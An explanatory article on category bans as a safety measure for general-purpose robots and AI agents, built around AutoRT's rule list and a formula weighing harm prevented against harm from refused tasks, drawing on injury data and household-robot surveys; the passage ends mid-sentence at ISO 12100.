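# Banning categories of tasks as a safety measure for general-purpose robots and AI agents

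## What it means to ban a category of tasks

A category ban forbids a robot or software agent to attempt any task in a named class, whatever the circumstances. Developers write these bans for general-purpose machines, which take instructions in ordinary language and so may be given a task that nobody has tested. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million, and most deployed robots repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. A rule about knives is unnecessary for a car-painting robot but necessary for one that tidies kitchens.

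AutoRT, a Google DeepMind research system from January 2024, is a clear early example of category bans. It let language models propose tasks for a fleet of office robots, and three of its written rules each banned a category. The first covered "tasks involving humans, animals or living things", the second "objects that are sharp, such as a knife", and the third "objects that are electrical, such as a computer or tablet".

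### How AutoRT used its rules

AutoRT existed to gather training data. Robots that learn from examples need recordings of arms handling many objects in many rooms, and collecting these by hand takes one person per robot. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, report about 77,000 trials over seven months in four office buildings, with more than 20 robots running at once at the peak and one person watching three to five of them. A person could set a theme, such as gardening, but language models invented the tasks themselves. Each trial ran as follows:

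1. The robot drove to a spot with objects on it, using a stored map of the building.
2. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, described the scene and named five objects in it, for instance soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge.
3. A language model received this description together with the rules and proposed up to ten tasks.
4. A second prompt, again containing the rules, put each proposal to a language model, which either chose a way of carrying out the task or rejected it with a reason.
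5. The system drew one of the accepted tasks at random and attempted it. Depending on the choice in step 4, the arm followed a short script that could only pick things up, or the learned action model RT-2, or a person steering by remote control.

The rules could therefore stop a task at step 3, by keeping it off the list, or at step 4. In one step 4 example from the paper, the model passed "use the scissors to cut a piece of paper on the table" to the human operator when its prompt did not include the rules. With the rules, it rejected the same task because scissors are sharp. The ban applied even though a person would have been steering the arm and cutting paper is one of the mildest uses of scissors.

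Ahn and colleagues called the full list of rules a robot constitution. Besides the three bans, it included rules adapted from the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, beginning with the rule that a robot "may not injure a human being". It also listed the limits of the robot's body. The robot had one arm, so it could not open a bottle, and it was not to lift anything heavier than a book.

### What separates a ban from other safety rules

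The Asimov rule and the ban on tasks involving humans both protect people, but a model needs different information to apply them. To apply "may not injure", it has to predict what will happen if the robot goes ahead, whereas to apply the ban it only has to recognize that the task involves a human. Once a task falls inside the banned class, other facts, such as the person's consent, a blunt blade or an unplugged appliance, don't change the answer.

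*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) gives examples of an unconditional prohibition, "Never touch a person," and a conditional one, "Never touch a person while holding a knife." Under the second rule, a robot can put the knife down and then help someone out of a chair. The paper's system is built on conditional prohibitions. These are similar to conditional permissions, which developers can use instead of a ban to allow a task only when stated conditions hold, such as a distance, a speed or a person's approval.

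Unlike a ban on tasks, a limit on force or speed restricts how a robot moves, regardless of the purpose. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), a test framework in which language models operate robot arms through software commands, a guard clips each command to the arms' operating limits. An arm can still pick up a knife if it stays within those limits. AutoRT also paused its robots automatically when the force on a joint passed a threshold.

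A request for confirmation leaves the task available and lets a person decide. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a DeepMind benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a robot's planning model requests human intervention when it is uncertain. Under a category ban, such a request would be pointless because nobody present has the authority to approve the task.

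A robot can instead judge danger case by case. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robot agents hold back when they should, includes a prompt that tells the robot to abstain if an instruction "would create an avoidable safety risk". The prompt doesn't single out any class of object or person, so a model following it might accept a task involving a knife on a chopping board but refuse the same task when the knife is next to a toddler.

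Banning a category of tasks still requires judgement. The machine no longer has to predict whether a task is dangerous, but something still has to decide whether the task falls in the banned category, such as whether a fork is sharp or whether moving a chair "involves" the person sitting in it. A ban is therefore worthwhile only if the machine classifies tasks better than it predicts danger.

### The parts of a robot and of a software agent

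A general-purpose robot usually has three layers of software. The top layer is the planner, a language or vision-language model that turns an instruction and a camera image into steps. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a current planner that talks with people, follows a video feed, plans a task of several steps and then passes the movement itself to a second model. This second model, the action model, turns a step such as "pick up the sponge" into motor commands and is often called a vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced DeepMind's newest action model in November 2026 as the company's most capable. The bottom layer is a low-level controller that converts the commands into motor currents many times a second and can enforce fixed limits on force and speed.

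Each layer receives different information. The planner receives an instruction such as "slice the bread", and the action model receives "pick up the knife" and a picture of the worktop. The controller receives only numbers, such as target angles for the joints, which don't distinguish a knife from a spoon. A force limit therefore suits the controller, but a category ban has to act in a higher layer, where the task is still described in words.

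A tool-using agent is a language model that acts through software, for example a browser, a terminal or a payment service. Its parts correspond roughly to those of a robot:

| Job | Robot | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the steps | Planner | Language model |
| Turn a step into an action | Action model | Tool call: the command, click or payment request that the language model writes |
| Carry out the action within fixed limits | Low-level controller | The program behind the tool, with its own permissions and caps |

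Robots and software agents differ most in the middle row. A robot's action model is a second learned system that can fail even when the plan is sound, whereas a software agent typically writes its own tool calls. But robot designs are becoming more like software agents. Hansen and Xu explain that developers can declare action models and navigation software as tools, which the planner then calls just as it calls Google Search. For such a planner, "do not handle knives" and "do not make payments" are the same kind of rule, because each forbids a class of tool calls.

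### Why developers choose bans

Bans are easy to write down and check. AutoRT's took three sentences. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) makes a similar case for written rules in general, because people can inspect, edit and refer to them.

In the body of their AutoRT paper, Ahn and colleagues describe the safety rules as discouraging the handling of "sharp and fragile objects", but the rules printed in the appendix include nothing about fragile objects. A reader who compares the two can find this gap in a minute, whereas finding the same omission in a model's trained behavior would take many trials with glassware.

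A ban also works without a forecast of each case. AutoRT's robots entered rooms whose contents the team had not catalogued, and the models proposed more than 6,650 different instructions, too many for anyone to have assessed in advance. The alternative was to rely on the models to recognise danger, which recent evidence suggests they do poorly. *Inspect Robots* tested six language models, including several of the strongest in 2026, on four unsafe instructions, with 20 trials of each. Four of the models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. No model refused any of the other three instructions in more than one trial out of 20, although the tasks could endanger people in the room, for example by starting a fire.

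Most of the models rejected the request that looks violent and accepted the ones whose danger lies in what happens afterwards, which is suggestive, though four instructions are a small sample. A rule like AutoRT's third would bar a task with a toaster because a toaster is electrical, so the model would not have to foresee a fire. It would still have to recognise the toaster as electrical and follow the rule, which is easier but not trivial.

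Bans are also more appealing when a robot acts many times a day. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. A ban leaves the error rate unchanged but removes some of the movements in which an error would do the most damage, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes involve objects like sponges rather than blades.

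Ahn and colleagues presented their bans as provisional. Their safety rules covered tasks they described as unsafe or undesired "based on current capabilities in deployment", and those capabilities were low. The pick-up script, which ran about 95% of the trials, succeeded in 21% of them. RT-2 succeeded in 4.7%, and even human operators working by remote control managed only 82%. Failing at about four pick-ups in five is reason enough not to let a robot hold a knife.

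Capabilities have since changed. In July 2026 Parada presented Gemini Robotics 2 as an advance in working alongside people, with a planner that can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. This does not repeal AutoRT's first rule, which concerned tasks involving people rather than people being nearby. AutoRT's robots already shared their buildings with office workers. But the approach is moving from banning tasks towards setting conditions on them, and this exposes a weakness in how AutoRT's bans were written. The reason for the bans was the state of the technology in 2024, but the rules include no date, success rate or other detail that would let a later reader tell whether that reason still applied.

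### Missed tasks and false blocks

A ban can go wrong in two ways. A missed task is a banned task that the system attempts because it doesn't recognise it as banned. For example, a robot might mistake a box cutter for a marker pen and pick it up. In a false block, the system refuses a task that the rule's authors never meant to ban, as when a robot refuses to move a teddy bear because bears are animals. Both errors are judged by what the authors meant, which their wording may express poorly.

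AutoRT's prompt bans tasks involving living things or electrical objects, but the scope of those bans is unclear from the worked examples the team included to teach the model the format for accepting and rejecting tasks. One example assigns "put the beans into the coffee grinder" to the human operator, although most coffee grinders are electrical. Another accepts pouring a kettle into a potted plant. Either the team meant the bans more narrowly than it wrote them, or the examples taught the model to miss barred tasks.

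Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), summarises the bans as covering "humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances". The summary drops "living things", which suggests that watering plants was always acceptable, but "electrical appliances" describes a coffee grinder better than a tablet. Anyone counting AutoRT's missed tasks would have to settle such questions first, because an attempt at the coffee grinder is an error on one reading of the ban and correct behaviour on the other.

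The two errors are seldom equally serious. In AutoRT, a missed task could leave an unreliable arm holding a blade, while a false block removed one suggestion from a list, and the system could generate another. Ahn and colleagues therefore preferred rejecting too much to rejecting too little, though their filter still let some unsuitable tasks through. That preference was reasonable because the robots were collecting data, and nobody needed the tasks themselves done, such as cutting a piece of paper.

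When a robot that people pay for refuses a task, someone will usually still need it done. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a humanoid to bring water for her pills. AutoRT's first rule, read literally, bars the errand because it involves a human. The resident still needs the water, so either a busy staff member fetches it or she gets it herself and risks a fall. A ban could therefore block every task it was meant to block, and no others, and still leave people worse off. A category ban should be judged by whether it reduces total harm, including the harm that results when people get the task done without the machine.

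## Estimating the harm a ban prevents and the work it forbids

To compare total harm with and without a category ban, follow each request for a barred task to its end. The robot may attempt the task, a person or another machine may do it instead, or it may stay undone. Six quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- N, the number of barred tasks that users request
- r, recall, the share of those requests that the system rejects
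- h, the harm per attempt when the robot does the task
- s, the share of rejected tasks that someone does another way
- a, the harm per attempt of that other way
- o, the harm when nobody does the task

Without a ban, the robot attempts all N tasks and the total harm is N·h. With a ban, it still attempts the missed tasks, which number N·(1 − r). Each of the N·r rejected tasks leads to an average harm of s·a + (1 − s)·o, or "fallback harm" for short. Subtracting the total with the ban from the total without it gives:

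harm prevented = N·r·(h − s·a − (1 − s)·o)

The ban lowers total harm only if h exceeds the fallback harm. Higher recall, meaning the system recognises more of the barred tasks, makes the ban's effect larger but doesn't change whether the ban helps or hurts.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. Users request N = 100,000 barred tasks a year, and the system rejects 90% of them (r = 0.9). People find another way to do 80% of the rejected tasks (s = 0.8), causing a = 5 injuries per 100,000 attempts. Tasks left undone lead to o = 1 injury per 100,000. The fallback harm is then (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 1) = 4.2 injuries per 100,000 rejected tasks.

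If the robot causes h = 20 injuries per 100,000 attempts, the ban prevents 0.9 × (20 − 4.2), or about 14 injuries a year. A developer who counted only the injuries the robot causes would report 18 prevented and overlook nearly four injuries among people who did the work themselves or went without it.

If h = 2, the ban adds about two injuries a year, because 0.9 × (2 − 4.2) is about −2. The developer would still see injuries fall from 2 a year to 0.2 in its incident log, because people don't report injuries from cutting their own bread to a robot company.

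In both cases the ban also stops the robot from doing 90,000 tasks, of which people do 72,000 another way and leave 18,000 undone. The formula includes only the resulting harm, so any assessment needs to list the lost work separately.

The estimate also needs a term for false blocks. Suppose users also request M permitted tasks and the system wrongly refuses a share f of them. Each refusal replaces the robot's harm on that task with the fallback harm, so false blocks add M·f × (fallback harm − robot's harm). This usually increases total harm, since permitted tasks should be the ones the robot does well.

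To continue the example, let M be 900,000, with a fallback harm of 4.2 injuries per 100,000 and a robot harm of 1 per 100,000. A false-block rate of 2% then adds 0.6 injuries, which hardly matters if the ban prevents 14. But if h were 5, the ban would prevent only 0.7 injuries, and a false-block rate of 2.5% would cancel that benefit.

The formula uses averages, which can mislead if the system rejects mildly harmful tasks but misses very harmful ones. A robot might reject every task with a butter knife but fail to recognise a box cutter. Recall would look high while most of the danger got through, so h should be the average harm of the tasks the system rejects.

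### Why a better robot can reverse the result

As a robot improves, h falls, but the fallback harm stays roughly the same because people don't get better at slicing bread. In the example, the two are equal at 4.2 injuries per 100,000. Once h falls below that rate, the ban adds harm, even if its wording and recall haven't changed.

Competence also matters because when a robot fails at a task, someone still has to do it or go without, so h should include the fallback harm that follows failed attempts. Let d be the injuries the robot itself causes per attempt, and p the share of attempts that succeed. Then h is d plus (1 − p) times the fallback harm, and the ban lowers harm only if d exceeds p times the fallback harm.

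AutoRT's pick-up script succeeded 21% of the time. At that rate, and with the invented fallback harm of 4.2, a robot would have to cause fewer than 0.9 injuries per 100,000 attempts to be worth allowing, because a person still has to do the job about four times in five. At 82%, the success rate of AutoRT's human operators, the limit rises to 3.4. As a robot improves, it tends to cause fewer injuries and its limit also rises. A developer can calculate this break-even rate when it writes a ban and record it next to the rule, so that later staff know when to reconsider the ban.

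### Rare, severe injuries

Counting injuries can mislead because it gives a bruise the same weight as a crushed spine. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims for robot-related injuries. Six were for permanent total disability, meaning that the worker could never return to any job, and these six accounted for 49% of all costs. They averaged about $678,000 each, compared with $816 for claims that involved medical care and at most a week off work.

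A ban that raises the number of injuries can still be justified if the injuries it prevents are severe enough. Suppose the injuries caused by the earlier robot with h = 2 cost the Ohio average of $7,718 each, while people who do the work themselves suffer only minor injuries at $816 each. Per 100,000 tasks, the robot's injuries would cost about $15,400 and the fallback injuries about $3,400. The ban would add two injuries but save about $10,800. Assuming that people suffer only minor injuries favours the ban, and the assumption is false for any task with a risk of falling.

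A ban can also be right because nobody knows h yet. If a robot makes n attempts without an injury, the true injury rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. AutoRT ran about 77,000 trials, so even if none of them had hurt anyone, the rate could have been as high as 3.9 injuries per 100,000 trials, almost the same as the invented fallback harm. Those trials were also of tasks the rules allowed, so a developer could learn little from them about the risk of handling knives.

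Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that h is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 100. The expected value is 11.8, well above 4.2, so the ban is worth having until testing rules out the higher value. This argument weakens as attempts accumulate, but a developer that never tests the barred task, even in a laboratory or with a dummy, can keep making it indefinitely.

### Where people get hurt at home

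The best public evidence on everyday injuries in the United States comes from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC) National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). It uses emergency cases from a sample of about 100 hospitals to estimate national injury totals by the product involved. *Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States* (Schroeder, 2026) estimates a total of 15,069,000 injuries in 2024. A separate CPSC table for the same year covers smaller product groups, including the two kinds of cooking appliance at the bottom of this list.

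| Product group | Emergency-department injuries, 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, ramps, landings, floors | 3,046,000 | 20% |
| Beds, mattresses, pillows | 1,107,000 | 7% |
| Chairs and sofas | 751,000 | 5% |
| Bathtubs and showers | 653,000 | 4% |
| Knives and other unpowered cutlery | 410,000 | 3% |
| Ladders and stools | 273,000 | 2% |
| Small kitchen appliances | 71,972 | 0.5% |
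| Cooking ranges and ovens | 57,658 | 0.4% |

Knives and cooking appliances together account for less than 4% of the injuries. A much broader count of sharp and electrical products comes to about 1.3 million injuries, or 8%. It adds razors, axes, saws, power tools, mowers, trimmers, refrigerators, laundry machines, heaters, fans, air conditioners, lamps, televisions, sound equipment, grooming devices and cords. It also includes many mowers and stoves that run on fuel rather than electricity. One injury can be counted under up to three products, so the number of separate injuries is lower.

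The total includes roughly 4 million injuries in the sports and recreation groups. Leaving them out raises the generous estimate of the share to about 12%, still less than half the share for stairs and floors.

Falls account for an even larger share of deaths. Schroeder estimates that 59,900 deaths in 2023 were related to consumer products. Falls contributed to 70% of them and fires to 5%, while cuts and electric current together accounted for 350 deaths, or 0.6%.

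AutoRT's second and third rules therefore address a small part of the harm that happens in homes. A robot could leave a bucket at the top of the stairs without handling anything sharp, electrical or alive. It would pass all three rules but create a hazard of the most common kind. A robot could also prevent a fall by carrying laundry downstairs for its owner. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which drew some of its test questions from hospital injury reports, describes a 68-year-old woman who fetches a kitchen chair to stand on because she can't reach the top shelf of her closet. If a ban stops a robot from reaching the shelf for her, the alternative is to stand on the chair, so *a* should include the risk of doing that.

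### Why injury counts are a weak guide to robot harm

The formula needs injury rates per attempt, and the injury count for knives can be roughly converted into one. If each of the roughly 337 million people in the United States used a knife once a day, 410,000 emergency visits a year would be one for every 300,000 uses, or about 0.3 per 100,000. That is far below the invented figure of 5. People's low injury rate strengthens the case for banning robots from using knives. A robot would need about 900,000 attempts without an injury to show, at 95% confidence, that it was as safe.

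That comparison uses an average person, but many people who most want a robot's help are not average. Schroeder found 30.1 medically treated injuries per 100 people aged 85 and over, compared with 11.5 per 100 for the whole population. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* lists people 65 or older and children under 5 as the groups with the highest injury rates on stairs and floors. For a user with a tremor or a weak grip, *a* could be several times the national figure.

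NEISS is weaker still as a guide to h. Schroeder warns that the figures link injuries to products without showing that the products caused them. People also fail in different ways from robots. Someone slicing an onion usually cuts their own finger, whereas a robot doing the same task endangers whoever is standing beside it. A fault in a robot's software can also repeat in every home that runs the same version, while a person who misjudges a grip causes only one knife to slip.

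*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) gives some evidence of this mismatch. The researchers wrote scenarios based on NEISS records and asked models to pick the likeliest injury from four choices. Three leading models as of September 2025 averaged 92.3% accuracy. The researchers then gave models a particular robot's physical limits, such as its maximum load or the shape of its gripper, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and made most errors on grippers.

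Those models are now old, so the rates have probably changed, and one test used text while the other used images. But the contrast suggests that knowing how people get hurt doesn't help much in judging what a robot's body can do. A hospital record, for example, wouldn't mention that a pan turned in a clamp because its weight was off-centre.

### What injury records for robots exist

Most records of robot injuries come from factories. Suresh and colleagues searched Ohio's compensation database for words such as "robot" and "cobot", and three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matching accounts to decide whether a robot was involved. They confirmed 1,076 claims, of which 87% involved fixed robots and 6% involved mobile robots. Three-quarters of the confirmed claims came from manufacturing, and only 12 in two decades came from health care and social assistance.

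Many of the injuries had little to do with what the robot was doing. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or loading material, and nearly 19% of the claims involved a robot without power. Banning categories of tasks would have prevented few of these injuries.

Claims fell by 51% over the period, even though industry worldwide was installing far more robots each year. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology helped. But they had no count of the robots in Ohio or of the hours people spent near them, so nobody can turn the claims into a rate per attempt.

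Other US sources cover only the worst cases. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers filed with the federal workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. Accidents with stationary robots led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Those with mobile robots led to 27, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. *Robotics in the Workplace*, by the federal institute for occupational safety research (NIOSH), counts 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017.

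All of these series end before general-purpose robots began to spread. Rachman and colleagues report that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and could ship around 82,000 in 2026. The public record on these machines is mostly anecdotal. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports one case, in which engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". An incident like this proves that a kick is possible, but we can't estimate h from it without knowing how many demonstrations went well.

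Finding cases also takes a lot of work. In NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, investigators in Washington State describe searching injury data by keyword, much as the Ohio team did, and say that a standard classification for robot injuries would help. Until one exists, a developer has to keep its own record of attempts, injuries and near misses for each class of task. Counting attempts is as important as counting injuries, because both are needed to calculate an injury rate.

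### Which chores AutoRT's rules would remove

The estimate also includes the useful work that a ban forbids even when it works exactly as intended. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed what people want from household robots. It drew activities from time-use surveys and the how-to website WikiHow, and 1,461 people in the United States rated them in batches of 50, on a scale from 1 to 10, for how much they wanted a robot to do them. Each of the 2,090 activities received 50 ratings, and the averages ranged from 1.9 to 9.3.

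The eight most wanted activities were all cleaning jobs, which the first four rows below cover. The other three rows are also activities from the study. The middle column is an estimate of what each job needs. The last column applies AutoRT's rules literally, barring any task that involves handling a sharp or electrical object.

| Activity | What the robot would handle | Under AutoRT's three rules |
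|---|---|---|
| Wash floor; mop floors | Mop and bucket | Allowed |
| Clean bathrooms, a shower, toilet or bathtub | Sponge, brush, cleaning fluid | Allowed |
| Clean floors | Broom or vacuum cleaner | Allowed with a broom only |
| Clean after a wild party | Plates, bottles, perhaps broken glass | Allowed unless glass has broken |
| Put away groceries | Refrigerator door | Barred |
| Make gazpacho | Knife for the cucumber | Barred |
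| Make a strawberry slushie | Blender | Barred |

The bans on sharp and electrical objects would still allow six of the eight tasks people most want robots to do, and would only restrict the other two. *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier count in which cleaning made up nearly half of all domestic chores, which suggests that a cleaning robot could obey AutoRT's rules and still be worth owning.

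A ban would affect cooking much more, because most cooking needs a knife, an appliance or both. The survey had around 200 cleaning activities and more than 200 cooking activities, and losing nearly all the cooking would remove about a tenth of the whole list. The four-fifths of the list outside cleaning and cooking is a mixture, and a full count would mean deciding about borderline objects and then going through it line by line. For example, whether the robot can put away milk depends on whether opening the refrigerator door counts as a task "involving" an electrical object.

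*PAIR* (2026) asked 129 people what they would want from a robot that could move around the home and also control smart devices remotely. Every request involved at least one of 18 kinds of device, so a literal reading of AutoRT's third rule, the ban on electrical objects, would forbid them all. Even if every device accepted remote commands, ordinary smart-home software alone could complete only 39.6% of the requests. The other 60.4% needed a robot to move or look at something, so under a ban a person would have to do them or they would stay undone. Because the survey asked specifically about devices, these figures don't show how much of all wanted housework involves electricity.

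The evidence doesn't support using hours of work alone to measure what people lose under a ban. Ray and colleagues compared the BEHAVIOR-1K ratings with national data on how long Americans spend on activities and how they feel while doing them. Time spent on an activity did not predict whether people wanted a robot to do it. People more often wanted help with activities that brought little happiness or caused pain. The ratings and the feelings came from different people, so this pattern across chores doesn't show that people in pain want robots most. Still, losing help with a short, painful task may be worse than losing help with a long, painless one. Ray and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people wanted robots for jobs partly because the jobs were dangerous, and a ban is most likely to cover those jobs.

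### What "nothing near people" removes from care

BEHAVIOR-1K can't measure what people would lose under AutoRT's first rule, which bans tasks involving humans. Li and colleagues removed activities with other people or live animals before the survey began, because their simulator could not represent them. Only 5.74% of respondents reported a disability, so the survey included few of the people who would lose the most from a ban on personal help, and it did not ask them about that help.

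*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) asked disabled people what they would want from a robot arm they could steer with their eyes. They gave 14 answers. Eight concerned their own bodies: eating (three times), drinking (twice), applying makeup, brushing hair and scratching an itch. AutoRT's first rule bars all eight. Its other rules probably bar two more, reaching for cutlery and pressing the button of a lift or electric door. That leaves four answers: cleaning, opening a bottle and picking things up from the floor (twice).

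Family members and medical professionals gave a longer list of 13 kinds of task, and 6 of them also involve someone's body: brushing teeth, help with eating, preventing blood clots, putting on socks, going to the bathroom and help with walking. The samples are tiny, so the proportions could easily be different in larger ones. But it is clear enough that the rule removes tasks involving someone's body, and many of these users want a robot for exactly those tasks.

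A rule of "nothing near people" forbids more than a rule against tasks involving people. Both rules allow a robot to clean the floor of an empty room. But if the resident can't leave the room, the stricter rule forbids cleaning the floor or picking up a telephone dropped beside the bed. The stricter rule barely affects an office worker, because the robot can wait until evening.

Older people who still manage at home would lose a different kind of help. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) interviewed four adults aged 70 to 90, who had recurring difficulty finding things, taking medication and carrying objects. A robot could find a pair of glasses or carry a box without touching anyone, so AutoRT's rule might permit both, but a distance rule would often stop the robot from handing them over. The interviews also show that going without help has risks. Searching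 through drawers was tiring and could cause bumps and pinched fingers, and people with reduced strength had to make repeated trips to carry things.

None of these studies measured what happens when care is not provided, so o is the least supported number in the estimate. The invented example set it at 1 injury per 100,000 tasks, which might be reasonable for leaving bread unsliced but not for missing a dose of medicine. Suppose o is 30, a is still 5, and someone else is available for only half of the tasks. The fallback harm is then 17.5 injuries per 100,000 tasks. A robot that causes 15 injuries per 100,000 attempts is three times as dangerous as a human helper, but banning it would add harm because no helper is available half the time.

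The share of tasks that someone else takes over, s, varies from one home to the next, and a developer can begin to estimate it by interviewing residents. The interview guide in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023) has suitable questions about which daily tasks people find difficult, whether they spend most of the day alone and, if they live as a couple, which tasks they help each other with. Someone who is alone all day and struggles to reach a glass of water has a low s and a high o, so a ban that makes sense for the average household could do that person serious harm.

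## Writing the rule and choosing where it is enforced

The wording of a ban affects how many dangerous tasks it catches and how many safe ones it wrongly blocks, because a machine can apply a rule only to things it can detect. A rule about rooms is easy to apply because a robot with a map can usually work out which room it is in. A rule about sharpness is harder because the robot can only estimate sharpness from how an object looks on camera. The wording also limits where a developer can enforce the rule. For example, a motor controller can keep an arm out of an area but can't recognise a knife.

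### Five ways to draw a category

A developer worried about knife injuries could write any of these rules. Each bars some harmless tasks and allows some dangerous ones.

| Category drawn by | Example | What the machine must perceive | Harmless task it bars | Dangerous task it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No knives | The identity of everything it will touch | Moving a toy knife | Jabbing someone with a pen |
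| Action | No cutting | What each step of a task amounts to | Cutting a banana with a spoon | Carrying a bare knife across a room |
| Place | Nothing in the kitchen | Its own position | Fetching a cup | Picking up a knife in the dining room |
| Person present | Nothing near a child | Everyone nearby, and their ages | Folding towels beside a cot | Leaving a knife where a child will find it later |
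| Consequence | Nothing that could injure | What will happen afterwards | Almost anything, if "could" is taken literally | Any danger the model fails to foresee |

A ban on certain objects works only if the machine's description of each object shows whether the ban applies. AutoRT's language models received a text description of the camera image, not the image itself, and one of the tasks they proposed was "Pick up the blue and yellow object". A model can't apply a rule about sharp things to an object when the only information it has is the object's colour.

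A ban on an action applies whatever tool is used, but instructions often don't name the action. "Make gazpacho" involves chopping a cucumber, but the word "chop" may not appear until the planner has split the job into steps. The system therefore has to check the steps as well as the instruction.

Bans on places need the least perception. Each AutoRT robot received the boundaries of the area it should stay in, and the team had to change only these driving limits when it moved the system to a new building.

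Rules about people can depend on facts that a camera can't record. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the four-legged robot Spot is not intended for use in homes, or near children or others who "may not appreciate the hazards", unless its documentation allows it. A robot could estimate a person's height but couldn't tell whether they understand a hazard, so the customer has to apply that part of the rule.

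A ban on consequences is closest to what the developer wants to prevent, but it requires a prediction about each case, and a category ban was supposed to avoid that judgement. For knives, the most practical rule usually combines object and action by listing objects and the forbidden ways of handling them.

### How AutoRT's examples undercut its rules

AutoRT's filter prompt included 14 sample tasks with answers, five of which were rejections. Two tasks were rejected because the object was too heavy, one because it needed two hands, one because it involved picking up a shadow, and "Pick person" because it broke the Asimov rule against injury. No answer cited the bans on living things, sharp objects or electrical objects, although picking up a person plainly breaks the ban on living things.

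Some of the accepted samples, such as the coffee grinder and the potted plant, contradict the bans. The answer for the plant even renamed the task "water the plants", so the approval mentions the living thing. Another accepted sample involved a teddy bear, although the team's test scenes included lifelike toy animals that the robot should not touch. Those toys may have been stand-ins for real animals, but the prompt includes no explanation of how they differ from a teddy bear.

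It isn't clear how much damage this did. Ahn and colleagues printed the results for one test scene that contained scissors. The filter rejected all five tasks involving them and cited the sharp-object rule each time, even though it had no sample to copy. But scissors are an easy case for a rule that mentions knives, and no sample contradicted that rule. The filter seems more likely to miss tasks it should reject when they involve plants or appliances, where the samples contradict the rules.

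The remedy takes little work. Each ban needs at least one example of a task it allows and one of a task it forbids, both close to its boundary, and anyone who edits the rule should recheck the examples.

### Where a developer can enforce the ban

A ban is weakest in the terms of use, which bind the buyer but don't change what the robot can do. Under Hello Robot's *Terms of Sale*, buyers of the Stretch 4, a mobile robot with an arm, agree not to "knowingly purchase" it for high-risk activities such as firefighting, police work or hospital operations, but the robot would still run in a hospital. The terms also make users responsible for safety, so they probably do more to shift liability than to prevent injuries.

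A ban in the prompt at least reaches the machine, and a developer can change it in minutes. However, Ahn and colleagues warn that a model won't necessarily follow its prompt. The rules in a prompt can also conflict. One AutoRT rule required the robot to obey human orders unless they would injure someone or endanger the robot, with no exception for the three bans. If someone ordered the robot to fetch a knife, this rule would require it to obey, even though one of the bans would forbid the task. The conflict hardly mattered for AutoRT, which mostly generated its own tasks, but a household robot takes orders all day, so its prompt has to state that the ban outranks them.

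The team also left Asimov's clause about allowing harm through inaction out of the same prompt, explaining that its robot had limited agency. Without that clause, nothing in the constitution required the model to consider what would happen to a person whose request it refused.

Training puts the refusal into the model itself, where a user can't delete it by editing a prompt, but a trained refusal is slower to change and harder to inspect. Training also works less well for action models, which typically output motor commands and can't refuse in words. If a developer leaves knives out of the training data, the action model will probably handle them clumsily, which is worse than refusing to touch them. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its model card (a summary of a model's uses and limits) *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) that the action model generalises poorly to tasks unlike its training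 data. The company recommends pairing such models with a reasoning model that judges whether a task is safe.

A separate checking model gives the system a second chance to catch a barred task, if the checker has enough information. AutoRT's filter received the rules and the wording of each task, but not the image or the scene description. It could reject "push chair person is sitting on", one of the examples the team wrote to provoke unsafe proposals. If the proposal had been only "push the chair", the filter would have had no information about the person. A checker given the camera image and the planner's steps could catch this.

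Human operators in AutoRT also checked each task before steering the arm. In a sample of tasks that the team labelled, the operators rejected every unsuitable task that the filter had let through.

Limits enforced by a sensor or controller hold even when all the higher-level models are wrong, but they work only for categories that a machine can measure. A robot can estimate weight from the load on its joints and read surface temperature with an infrared sensor. No common sensor measures sharpness from a distance, so a ban on sharp objects usually has to rely on a model to recognize them.

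The strongest measure is to remove the object or the robot's ability to use it. A robot that can't open a locked drawer can't pick up the knife inside, whatever its planner decides. Blocking a website or withholding a payment tool restricts a software agent in a similar way. During regular operation, AutoRT's team removed unsafe objects from the robots' surroundings and added harmless ones, such as plastic toys and soda cans, for variety. The written bans therefore had fewer chances to fail than they would in a home, where people need knives and locking them away makes cooking harder.

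### The order of measures in ISO 12100

Engineers ranked safety measures in a similar way long before robots ran on language models. ISO 12100, the international standard on general principles for safe machine design, sets out three steps for reducing a risk, to take in this order:

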